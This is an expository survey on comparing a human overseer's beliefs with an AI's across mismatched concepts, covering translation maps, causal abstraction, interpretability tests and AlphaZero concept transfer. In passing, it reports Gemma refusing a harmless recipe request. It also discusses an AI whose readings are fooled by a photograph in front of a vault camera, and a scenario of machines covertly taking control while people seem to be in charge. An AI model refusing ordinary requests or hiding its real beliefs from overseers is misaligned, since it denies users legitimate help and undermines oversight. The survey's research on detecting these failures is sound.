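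Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, studied the general case of such maps. A map that takes one point to several turns an ordinary probability into a lower and an upper one. Here the lower probability is the AI's total probability for its cells that lie wholly inside the human's cell, and the upper one is its total for all cells that overlap the human's cell. The gap between them is the probability the AI gives to cells that straddle the boundary, and it is sometimes small enough for the bounds to be useful. For example, if the AI's probabilities were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its credence in 1–4 would lie between 0.6 and 0.7. It would then be more confident than the human by between 0.03 and 0.12 bits, whichever map is used.

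Spreading the AI's 0.7 evenly over states 4, 5 and 6 gives a single number, 0.43, but that number depends on the list of eight states, which a real overseer doesn't have. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* shows how much the list matters. Someone who knows nothing about an object, and whose only relevant word is "colourful", will spread her probability evenly and give "colourful" 1/2. If she instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means at least one of them, then seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the same rule gives 7/8. In the eight-state example, an overseer who thought of the AI's middle cell as two possibilities, "state 4" and "state 5 or 6", would set q at 1/2 and get a credence of 0.55. The AI would then seem more confident than the human, whereas at 0.43 it seemed less confident.

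Halpern and Koller prove that this problem extends beyond one particular rule. Any method that ignores irrelevant information, and whose conclusions never depend on how the possibilities are described, can do essentially no more than logical deduction. In the eight-state example, deduction gives only the interval from 0.2 to 0.9. As a compromise, they suggest requiring conclusions to stay the same under only certain changes of description. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" might count as a fair change, but replacing "red" with "sparrow" would not. An overseer should therefore report 0.43 only if she can explain why her way of dividing the middle cell is the right one. Otherwise, she should report the interval.

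More questions will narrow the interval only if the AI has a finer variable that nobody has asked about yet. If it has only the three cells, it has no opinion about state 4 to discover.

### Finding a map from the way two models work

So far the map has come from someone who could see how the cells overlap. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) tried to compute one from the two models alone, so that an agent could keep its goals when its model changed. For example, an agent with a goal stated in terms of atoms, such as keeping a room at a certain temperature, might adopt a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic. It would then need a map from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and the same map can translate beliefs.

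His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to its next hidden state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The agent's old and new models use the same actions and readings. In his example, the agent first believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, but it stays put if it steps against an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

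De Blanc looks for two maps. One, φ, takes each of the five places to a probability distribution over the four. The other goes back from four to five, and he calls it φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He wants the maps to let each model simulate the other. To predict a step in the five-place corridor, one can translate the starting place into the four-place model with φ, take the step there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should be close to the five-place model's own. The same should hold in the other direction, and each model should also predict the other's sensor readings.

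Let Tˣ be the table that gives, for action x, the probability of each next place from each current place, and let A be the table that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each place. A subscript 0 marks the old four-place model and a subscript 1 the new one. The maps should minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁, A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀, A₁φ⁻¹),

where each product applies its right-hand factor first, and D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns of two tables. (The formula printed in the paper puts a further φ⁻¹ in front of A₀φ and a further φ in front of A₁φ⁻¹. That can't be right, because those products are already probabilities of sensor readings, and the two maps apply only to places. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

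He started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The search got stuck in several different local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | 1st of 5 | 2nd of 5 | 3rd of 5 | 4th of 5 | 5th of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1st of 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2nd of 4** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **3rd of 4** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **4th of 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and this φ⁻¹:

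| | 1st of 4 | 2nd of 4 | 3rd of 4 | 4th of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1st of 5** | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| **2nd of 5** | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| **3rd of 5** | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| **4th of 5** | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| **5th of 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translation maps each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so an agent that wanted to stand at the old corridor's right end will want to stand at the new corridor's right end, as most people would expect.

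The translation is least accurate at the middle place. If the agent steps left from there, the five-place model puts it in the second place for certain. Translating through the four-place model gives the second place a probability of only about 0.35, and gives about 0.51 to the left end, where the agent would be looking at a wall. No map could do much better, because the four-place corridor has no middle place. The map back must still give the middle place some probability. Otherwise the translated prediction would rule out arriving there, and the KL divergence would be infinite whenever the five-place model allows it.

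When De Blanc translates from five places to four and back, the middle place comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, compared with 0.360 for the place on its left and 0.355 for the place on its right. De Blanc's description of the round trip as close to leaving everything where it was is therefore generous for the middle place. An overseer could still use the round trip as a warning by running it on every state of an AI's model. She shouldn't rely on the translation of any state that doesn't come back as itself.

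This loss can make different beliefs look the same. Suppose one agent uses the five-place model and is certain that it is in the middle. After translation, it appears to think it is equally likely to be in the second or third of four places. Suppose a second agent uses the four-place model and has no idea which of those two places it is in. The measured divergence between the two agents would be practically zero, even though the first knows exactly where it is and the second does not.

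The method can also find a disagreement where there is none. An agent with the five-place model and no idea where it is gives each place a probability of 0.2. Translated with φ, this becomes about (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), because the middle place's share goes to its two neighbours. An equally ignorant agent with the four-place model gives each place 0.25. The divergence is 0.03 bits, and it comes entirely from the way the two models divide the corridor. Translating in the other direction gives about 0.04 bits. A researcher who found a divergence this small between a human and an AI would want to know how much of it could come from the difference in variables alone.

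De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and points out that it becomes intractable for large models. It also needs both models written out as tables, which nobody has for a person or a modern neural network.

### Requiring interventions to translate as well

The corridor agent can change only its own position. The theory of causal abstraction tests a map more severely by considering interventions on any part of the world. It uses causal models, which have an equation for each variable that computes its value from other variables and outside influences. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. For example, setting a barometer's needle by hand replaces the equation that makes the needle depend on air pressure, but doesn't change the weather.

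Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when a detailed causal model and a coarser one can both describe the same system. A gas, for example, has a description in terms of its molecules and another in terms of temperature and pressure. To predict the effect of heating it, one can work out how every molecule will move and then calculate the temperature, or one can reason about temperature from the start. The two routes should give the same answer. Let c be the map from detailed states to coarse ones, and let i* be the coarse counterpart of a detailed intervention i. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted i,

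c(detailed distribution after i) = coarse distribution after i*.

With no intervention at all, this reduces to the ordinary comparison of translated probabilities. The extra demands come from the other values of i.

Rubenstein and colleagues use total cholesterol as their example of a map that fails. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and experiments that raised it through diet gave contradictory results. According to the account they take from the American Heart Association, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Suppose that the risk of heart disease is 10 per cent, that a diet which raises LDL increases it to 12 per cent, and that a diet which raises HDL by the same amount reduces it to 8 per cent. The coarse model represents both diets as the same change, "total cholesterol goes up", so any single risk it gives for that change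 will be wrong by at least two percentage points for one of the diets.

This kind of test can distinguish translations that ordinary observation can't. Suppose an overseer has matched one of the AI's variables to "the diamond is in the vault", but the variable tracks whether the camera shows a diamond. The two agree on every day without a theft. She now intervenes in the AI's model so that the camera plays a recording of an empty vault. The AI's variable switches to "no diamond", but in her own model a false recording leaves the diamond where it is, so the translation fails. She found the error without waiting for a theft, but she had to think of tampering and know how to carry it out inside the AI's model.

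Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. They took two unrelated models, allowed no interventions in either, and assigned probability 1 to a single state in each. A map that sends every state of one model to the other's single probable state then counts as an exact transformation. Because this example depends on the choice of probabilities, they defined a uniform transformation, which has to work whatever probabilities the detailed model gives to its outside influences. This requirement is sensible for oversight too, because a map that works only in situations the AI considers likely could fail in an unlikely situation that worries the overseer.

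The choice of interventions can create a second loophole. Suppose one pair of lamps is wired so that the second always copies the first, while the lamps in another pair are independent. If an experimenter may set only the first lamp in the wired pair, and may set the independent lamps only to matching values, the two systems behave identically. Each is a uniform transformation of the other, although their wiring is different. Beckers and Halpern closed this loophole by letting the map between states determine which interventions correspond. They also required every coarse state to be the translation of some detailed state. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the coarse model must also have a detailed counterpart, and the two models must agree for every detailed intervention that has a coarse counterpart. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable must also have its own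 separate group of detailed variables.

The strictest versions exclude some translations that people often use. In one example, the detailed model describes a falling object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and the coarse model describes it by its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. Setting all three detailed variables fixes both energies. Setting only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so the matching intervention in the coarse model is to set nothing. But the energies depend on the mass, so the coarse model gets the result wrong and is not a strong abstraction. It passes the weaker test if the experimenter always sets all three variables together.

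A model can also pass while leaving out something important. Beckers and Halpern describe a referendum with 99 voters and two advertisements. The coarse model keeps the vote totals for three groups of 33 voters and replaces the overall count with a variable for which side won. This is a good abstraction if the experimenter intervenes only on the advertisements. If the overseer simplifies the model further, keeping only the advertisements and the winner, it can still be accurate about what it covers, but she can no longer distinguish an AI that expects to win by one vote from one that expects a landslide.

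### Approximate and learned abstractions

Real models rarely match exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) notes that some interventions in a detailed model only partially intervene on a coarse variable, as when an experimenter changes one voter's mind but not the rest of the group's. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) measures a map's error as the largest distance between the distributions that the two routes produce, which can be calculated as KL divergence. In the cholesterol example, the error is at least two percentage points. The largest error is more useful to an overseer than the average, because a single badly translated intervention may be the one that matters.

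Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, take another approach to the cholesterol problem. Most definitions of abstraction break down when detailed interventions with different effects correspond to the same coarse intervention. Their projected abstractions, which they tested on images, remain well defined in that case. A researcher can then ask meaningful causal questions about the coarse variable, but a patient whose total cholesterol has gone up still can't tell from the result whether to worry.

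Other researchers have tried to learn the map from data. How much this helps depends on what each method needs as input. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists these requirements for several methods. One method needs both full causal models, a list of the relevant detailed variables, and the coarse variable each belongs to, so it learns only how their values correspond. Another needs only the two causal graphs, a finite set of interventions with their translations, and samples from both models, which needn't be paired. An overseer rarely has her own world model in the form of a full causal model or a causal graph.

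Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, start from the detailed measurements alone. They assume that many detailed variables share the same causes and effects, so that a few hidden factors can account for the connections between them. They also assume that each factor is influenced by some detailed variables that influence no other factor, and that it influences some that no other factor influences. Under these assumptions they prove that the factors form a uniform transformation of the detailed model, and that the data determine the factors up to simple relabelling. This would be valuable for a network whose workings nobody can guess. But the factors need not match a human's variables, so the overseer would still have to translate them.

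### Several maps can pass

Two opposite translations can score equally well in the corridor example. Suppose the agent sees only whether it is at an end, not which end, and its only action is to take a step in a random direction. The left and right halves of the corridor then behave identically. If φ is the best map, φ with left and right swapped gets exactly the same score. One of these maps translates "I am at the left end" correctly and the other turns it into "I am at the right end", but neither model contains anything that identifies the correct one. Letting the agent see which end it is at would remove the ambiguity, much as Newman thought that knowing one relation directly would.

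Even without symmetry, there can be more than one map between a given detailed model and a given coarse one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states this non-uniqueness as a general fact. Researchers have studied the consequences most closely inside neural networks, where the detailed model is the network's computation and the coarse one is an algorithm that a human thinks the network might be using. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) supplies much of the theory, and extends exact transformation to interventions that change how a variable gets its value instead of fixing that value.

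The standard test swaps part of the network's internal state between two inputs. Take the sums 27 + 64 and 18 + 11. A person carries a one in the first sum, because the units add up to more than 9, but not in the second. If a researcher has found where the network stores the carry, he can copy that part of its state from the second sum into the first, and the network should then answer 81 instead of 91. The map's score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

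Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every candidate match. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on, they found perfect matches for both of the algorithms they tried, each in several places. A perfect match therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used, or where. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a similar point about exact transformations, which guarantee that two models agree under interventions but not that any particular part of the detailed model represents a given coarse variable.

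The problem gets worse as the maps get more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm for a task the network can do. In their experiments, this worked even for networks that couldn't do the task. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a complex enough map, even models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched the algorithm with a score of 100 per cent. A random network's internal state still contains the information in the sentence, so the map can do the computation that the network was supposed to do. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient, but linear maps came close to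 a perfect score only in the fully trained model. A high score from a simple map is therefore better evidence than the same score from a complex one, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Using only linear maps is not a complete defence either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent English speaker follows, that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". One direction in a language model's internal activity separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction pushes the next verb towards the plural. A linear map can join the two directions, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb as the rule predicts.

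They found the same fault when testing a reasonable hypothesis about the carry in two-digit addition. Intervening through their map controlled the answer well, but removing the two dimensions it used lowered the network's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the network seems barely to have needed them. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof. Plotting the two dimensions also revealed the fault. For a real feature, such as a verb agreeing in number with its subject, ordinary sentences already lie in the region that produces the right verb. For the false features, ordinary inputs lie in a neutral region between the two outputs, and only the intervention pushes them out of it.

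An overseer can run these checks on any map she plans to use to read the AI's beliefs. If several maps pass, she can translate the AI's belief with each and report the whole range, as with the interval in the eight-state example. Suppose three maps pass and put the AI's credence that a valve is open at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Averaging them would give 0.4, which none of the maps supports. She would do better to next try an intervention for which the third map gives a different prediction from the other two.

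## When one agent has no counterpart for the other's concept

An overseer can only test maps into her own states, so even the correct translation leaves out any AI concept for which she has no counterpart.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrates the loss with two examples. In one, the AI models bacteria and the human has only the concept "sick", so sicknesses seem to the human to come and go unpredictably. In the other, the AI's plan involves tiny machines that could easily overpower people, and computers built from these machines are steering events. If the overseer translates only the beginning of this history, people seem to be in control.

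Suppose she gives "people are in control" a probability of 0.99, and the AI's belief about that opening part translates to a probability of 1. The KL divergence of the translated belief from hers is log₂(1 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.01 bits. She would conclude that she and the AI agree and that the AI is, if anything, slightly less worried.

The overseer has a better chance with the bacteria if she asks about the future. Suppose the AI can distinguish a strain that clears up in a week from one that kills within a month, and is certain that Alice has the deadly one. Both strains translate to "Alice is sick" today. But the AI's prediction for next month translates to "Alice is dead", and the overseer would notice that this disagrees with her own prediction, even though she couldn't explain why. Christiano is fairly optimistic about missing concepts because, in his view, events that people can't understand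 are a problem only if they have consequences that people can understand.

He also imagines a human who lacks even the concept "sick", to whom Alice's cough would be just noise. Real people are more flexible, because they can think "something is wrong with Alice" without knowing what it is.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent who is uncertain about a proposition gives it a probability between 0 and 1, but an agent who is unaware of it gives it no probability, not even zero, because it is not among the propositions she considers. For example, if you ask two doctors whether germs made Alice ill, one who has read about germs and dismissed them will say no, while one who has never heard of them will ask what a germ is.

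Bayes' rule moves probability among the possibilities already on an agent's list, but it cannot add new ones. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways the list can grow. In their example, a filmgoer believes that tonight's film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy. Realising that the language might be easy or difficult splits his existing possibilities into finer ones (refinement). Realising that the film might be a drama adds a new possibility (expansion).

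### Leaving room for something else

An agent can prepare for an expansion by including a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Suppose a doctor thinks that Alice's cough comes from a cold (0.5), hay fever (0.3) or dust (0.2). If the doctor suspects that she has missed a cause, she can reserve 0.2 for "something else" and reduce the others to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16.

The catch-all makes one kind of comparison possible. Suppose the AI gives bacteria 0.9 and the doctor's three causes 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Without a catch-all, the doctor has no probability to compare with the AI's 0.9, and using zero would make the KL divergence infinite. The catch-all counts bacteria as "something else", which makes the divergence about 1.65 bits. She still doesn't know what the AI's explanation is, but she knows it has one she hasn't thought of, and she can look for it.

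This warning works only for expansions. When the AI's concept refines one of the human's, the translation puts it under a familiar label and puts nothing under "something else". For example, bacteria go under "sick", and the tiny machines go under "people are in control".

The catch-all is also an odd thing to have beliefs about. To update on the fact that the cough has lasted three weeks, the doctor needs to know how likely such a cough is if the cause is something else, which she can't work out. Steele and Stefánsson add that "none of the above" makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, some of which the agent by assumption can't articulate. They accept that people entertain such vague propositions, but doubt that rationality requires it. Karni and Vierø (2014) instead model decision makers who expect their awareness to grow and have beliefs about how likely they are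 to discover something they can't yet imagine.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Someone who becomes aware of a new possibility also has to decide what happens to her old probabilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed that the ratios between them should stay the same. If P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ her probability after it, then for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B with positive probability,

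P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Suppose the doctor has no catch-all, learns about bacteria, and assigns them a probability of 0.6. The old causes then share the remaining 0.4 in the same proportions as before.

| | Cold | Hay fever | Dust | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | none |
| After | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

If a test later rules out bacteria, Bayes' rule returns her probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which explains the name. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should initially give bacteria.

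Steele and Stefánsson state the rule only for basic propositions, which contain no "not" or "or". If it also applied to "a cold" and "not a cold", which were equally likely before the discovery, a cold would have to keep its probability of 0.5 however plausible bacteria seemed. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also relax the rule, but differently, by letting a discovery reduce the probability of some old possibilities to zero. Learning about bacteria might convince the doctor that dust never causes a cough like Alice's.

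### Discoveries that should change the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You become convinced that they are having an affair, not just a warm friendship. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to a warm friendship, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of the two probabilities fixed.

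Their scientific example is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of the theory, but they could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. When they learned of the theory and accepted it, their relative confidence in the possible answers changed.

Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the filmgoer thinks a thriller and a comedy are equally likely. He then realises that the film's language may be easy or difficult, and he gives "easy" a probability of 0.8 because the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded. If he thinks that 70 per cent of films in easy language are thrillers, but only 30 per cent of those in difficult language, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.62. Thriller and comedy are still the only genres he considers, but the ratio of their probabilities is no longer 1.

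A defender of the rule could say that the filmgoer already knew about the owner and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply, convincingly, that he could not have drawn the conclusion without the idea of language difficulty. Another defence splits the episode into two steps. The new possibility arrives first and leaves the ratios fixed, and then ordinary learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts this extra learning. The defence also makes the rule nearly empty, since one could attribute any change in the ratios to the second step.

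In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has the agent first revise what she is aware of and then extend her beliefs to the new possibilities. Roussos argues that philosophers need a theory of the revision before they can state a rule for the extension, such as reverse Bayesianism.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the old ratios between probabilities should stay the same when the discovery is irrelevant to the possibilities being compared. An overseer can't judge relevance before she knows what the discovery is, so she can't work out what she would believe with the AI's concept by rescaling her present probabilities. She has to learn the concept first and then reassess them.

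### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network encodes many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

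AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a vector v. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves, and compared the continuation that the search chose with worse ones that it rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity at the same step of the chosen and rejected continuations, they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

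v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

Such a v measures something the chosen plan has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

This procedure produces many vectors, and most are useless. To find the teachable ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much faster from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

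The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network, and kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the activity from human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original vectors. The test is indirect because it measures the network's activity on human games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in his games.

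Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions of some kind. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts. They first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

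| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. With another concept that involved giving up material for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the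 teaching but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if the concepts are treated as independent. The average gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

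The researchers compared the student network with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the study has no matching control group of grandmasters, so the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. The scoring also understated what the players knew, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

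*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, taken from the computer scientist Donald Michie. A program achieves "ultra-strong" learning if its teaching improves people's performance beyond what they could have achieved without it. The AlphaZero study comes close to this standard, but without a control group we can't tell how much the grandmasters gained from the concepts themselves.

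### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters may have learned to use AlphaZero's concepts, but they had no names for them. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to describe even after studying them. It is hard to ask a player how likely a position is to call for a concept that neither the player nor the questioner can name.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such concepts. They argue that long descriptions in ordinary language are not a practical substitute, because people would struggle to talk about houses if they had to describe one every time. For comparing beliefs, however, a long description seems largely sufficient, because two agents can assign it a probability as easily as they can a word, provided that both understand it. A new word is still useful because researchers who call something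 inside a network "sentiment" will tend to assume that it is what people mean by sentiment, and they are more likely to check if the label is unfamiliar.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Their method adds a new word, freezes the rest of the model, and adjusts only the new word's numbers until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, they had Gemma, a small Google model, score its own answers, and trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma scored its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked to make them "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when asked to make them "extremely not" this word. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. But when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused, which shows people some of what it scores as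 a bad answer.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a later version of Gemma new words for seven simple kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and put the summary in the prompt in place of the word. The summaries closed 83 per cent of the gap, so the model could describe most of the words well enough to reproduce their effects.

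Single-word synonyms did much worse. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma's synonym was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of another Google model's replies from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess this meaning, so "lack" doesn't give an overseer a description that people can understand. It still passes the test, which only checks whether a description has the intended effect on a model.

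Most of these concepts also began as human ones. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The model gave such answers 67 per cent of the time with this word, compared with 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt instead. Someone could use the word to control the model without being able to recognise such an answer.

### Comparing beliefs before and after learning the concept

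Before the overseer learns the AI's concept, she can compare her probabilities with the AI's for any consequences she can describe. If the concept falls outside her list of possibilities, she can also compare probabilities for "something else". She can't compare beliefs about the concept itself, because she doesn't have any.

Suppose the overseer and the AI both give a probability of 0.5 that Alice is sick, so their divergence on that question is zero. The AI gives 0.45 to the deadly strain and 0.05 to the mild one. The overseer then learns to tell the strains apart and, having no reason to favour either, gives each 0.25. The divergence is now 0.27 bits, although neither has changed their mind about whether Alice is sick. The earlier comparison missed the AI's 0.45 for the deadly strain, which the overseer would have wanted to know about all along. It did not miss a disagreement of 0.27 bits,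 because that disagreement did not exist until she formed an opinion about the strains.

If the AI teaches the overseer its concepts, she may pick up its opinions too. The AlphaZero study can't separate the two, because the grandmasters scored points for choosing AlphaZero's moves. This matters little in chess, where AlphaZero is the stronger player, but an overseer who has adopted the AI's judgement can no longer check it. She would do better to learn about the strains from past patients whose laboratory results are known, and to write down her own probability for Alice before she sees the AI's.

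## Information-theoretic measures of difference

The comparisons so far have required a translation map or a human who learns the AI's concept. Statisticians and information theorists have devised measures that can work without either. These measures differ mainly in what one must know to use them. One requires only the two agents' predictions. Others require a record of both agents' variables, or a list of states and a decision that depends on them. The least demanding measure requires only the two probability distributions, not what they describe, and is the least useful to an overseer.

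### Comparing predictions

However different their variables, the human and the AI share the observables Ω. Each can work out how likely every observation is by adding up the probabilities of the states that would produce it:

Q(ω) = Σ P(s), summed over the states s with O(s) = ω.

The AI's prediction Q′ comes from P′ and O′ in the same way. Both predictions are distributions over the same list, so their KL divergence is well defined. This is the predictive divergence, and it can be zero even when the agents' beliefs about the latent variables are far apart. For example, suppose the overseer and the AI hold these beliefs about the vault:

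| State | Camera shows | Overseer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Diamond stolen, photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Diamond stolen, no photograph | Empty vault | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overseer and the AI both assign a probability of 0.9 to the camera showing a diamond, so their predictive divergence is zero. But the overseer assigns 0.89 to the diamond being in the vault and the AI assigns 0.10, so the divergence of the AI's belief from the overseer's on that question is 2.41 bits, even though the two agents have no ontology mismatch. Seeing a diamond on the screen doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it raises the overseer's probability to 0.99 and the AI's only to 0.11.

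She can do much better by asking the AI to predict instead whether a guard who opened the vault would find a diamond. The predictive divergence on that question is the full 2.41 bits, and nobody has to send a guard. The method depends on someone thinking of the question and on the AI giving its real prediction.

A large divergence between two agents' predictions is better evidence of disagreement than a small one is of agreement. Merging states never increases KL divergence, so if the agents agree about what each state would look like, the divergence between their predictions can't exceed the divergence between their beliefs about the states. Any divergence above zero therefore means that the agents disagree, either about the state or about what it would look like.

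*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a family of networks that includes image classifiers and language models. Such a network turns each input into a vector, has another vector for each possible answer, and gives more probability to answers whose vectors line up better with the input's. For any KL divergence above zero, there are two such networks whose predictions are at least that close but whose input vectors are not related by any linear transformation. The proof builds the second network from the first by shuffling the answer vectors and moving each input vector so that it keeps its angle to the right answer's vector. Lengthening the answer vectors in both networks then pushes the probability of the right answer towards 1, so the divergence approaches zero while the input vectors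 stay as different as before.

KL divergence can be small even when two networks differ greatly in which classes they treat as similar. Suppose two networks classify a picture of a cat, and both assign "cat" a probability of 0.999. The first assigns 0.0009 to "dog" and 0.0001 to "truck", and the second assigns the reverse. The divergence between them is only 0.0025 bits. Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations.

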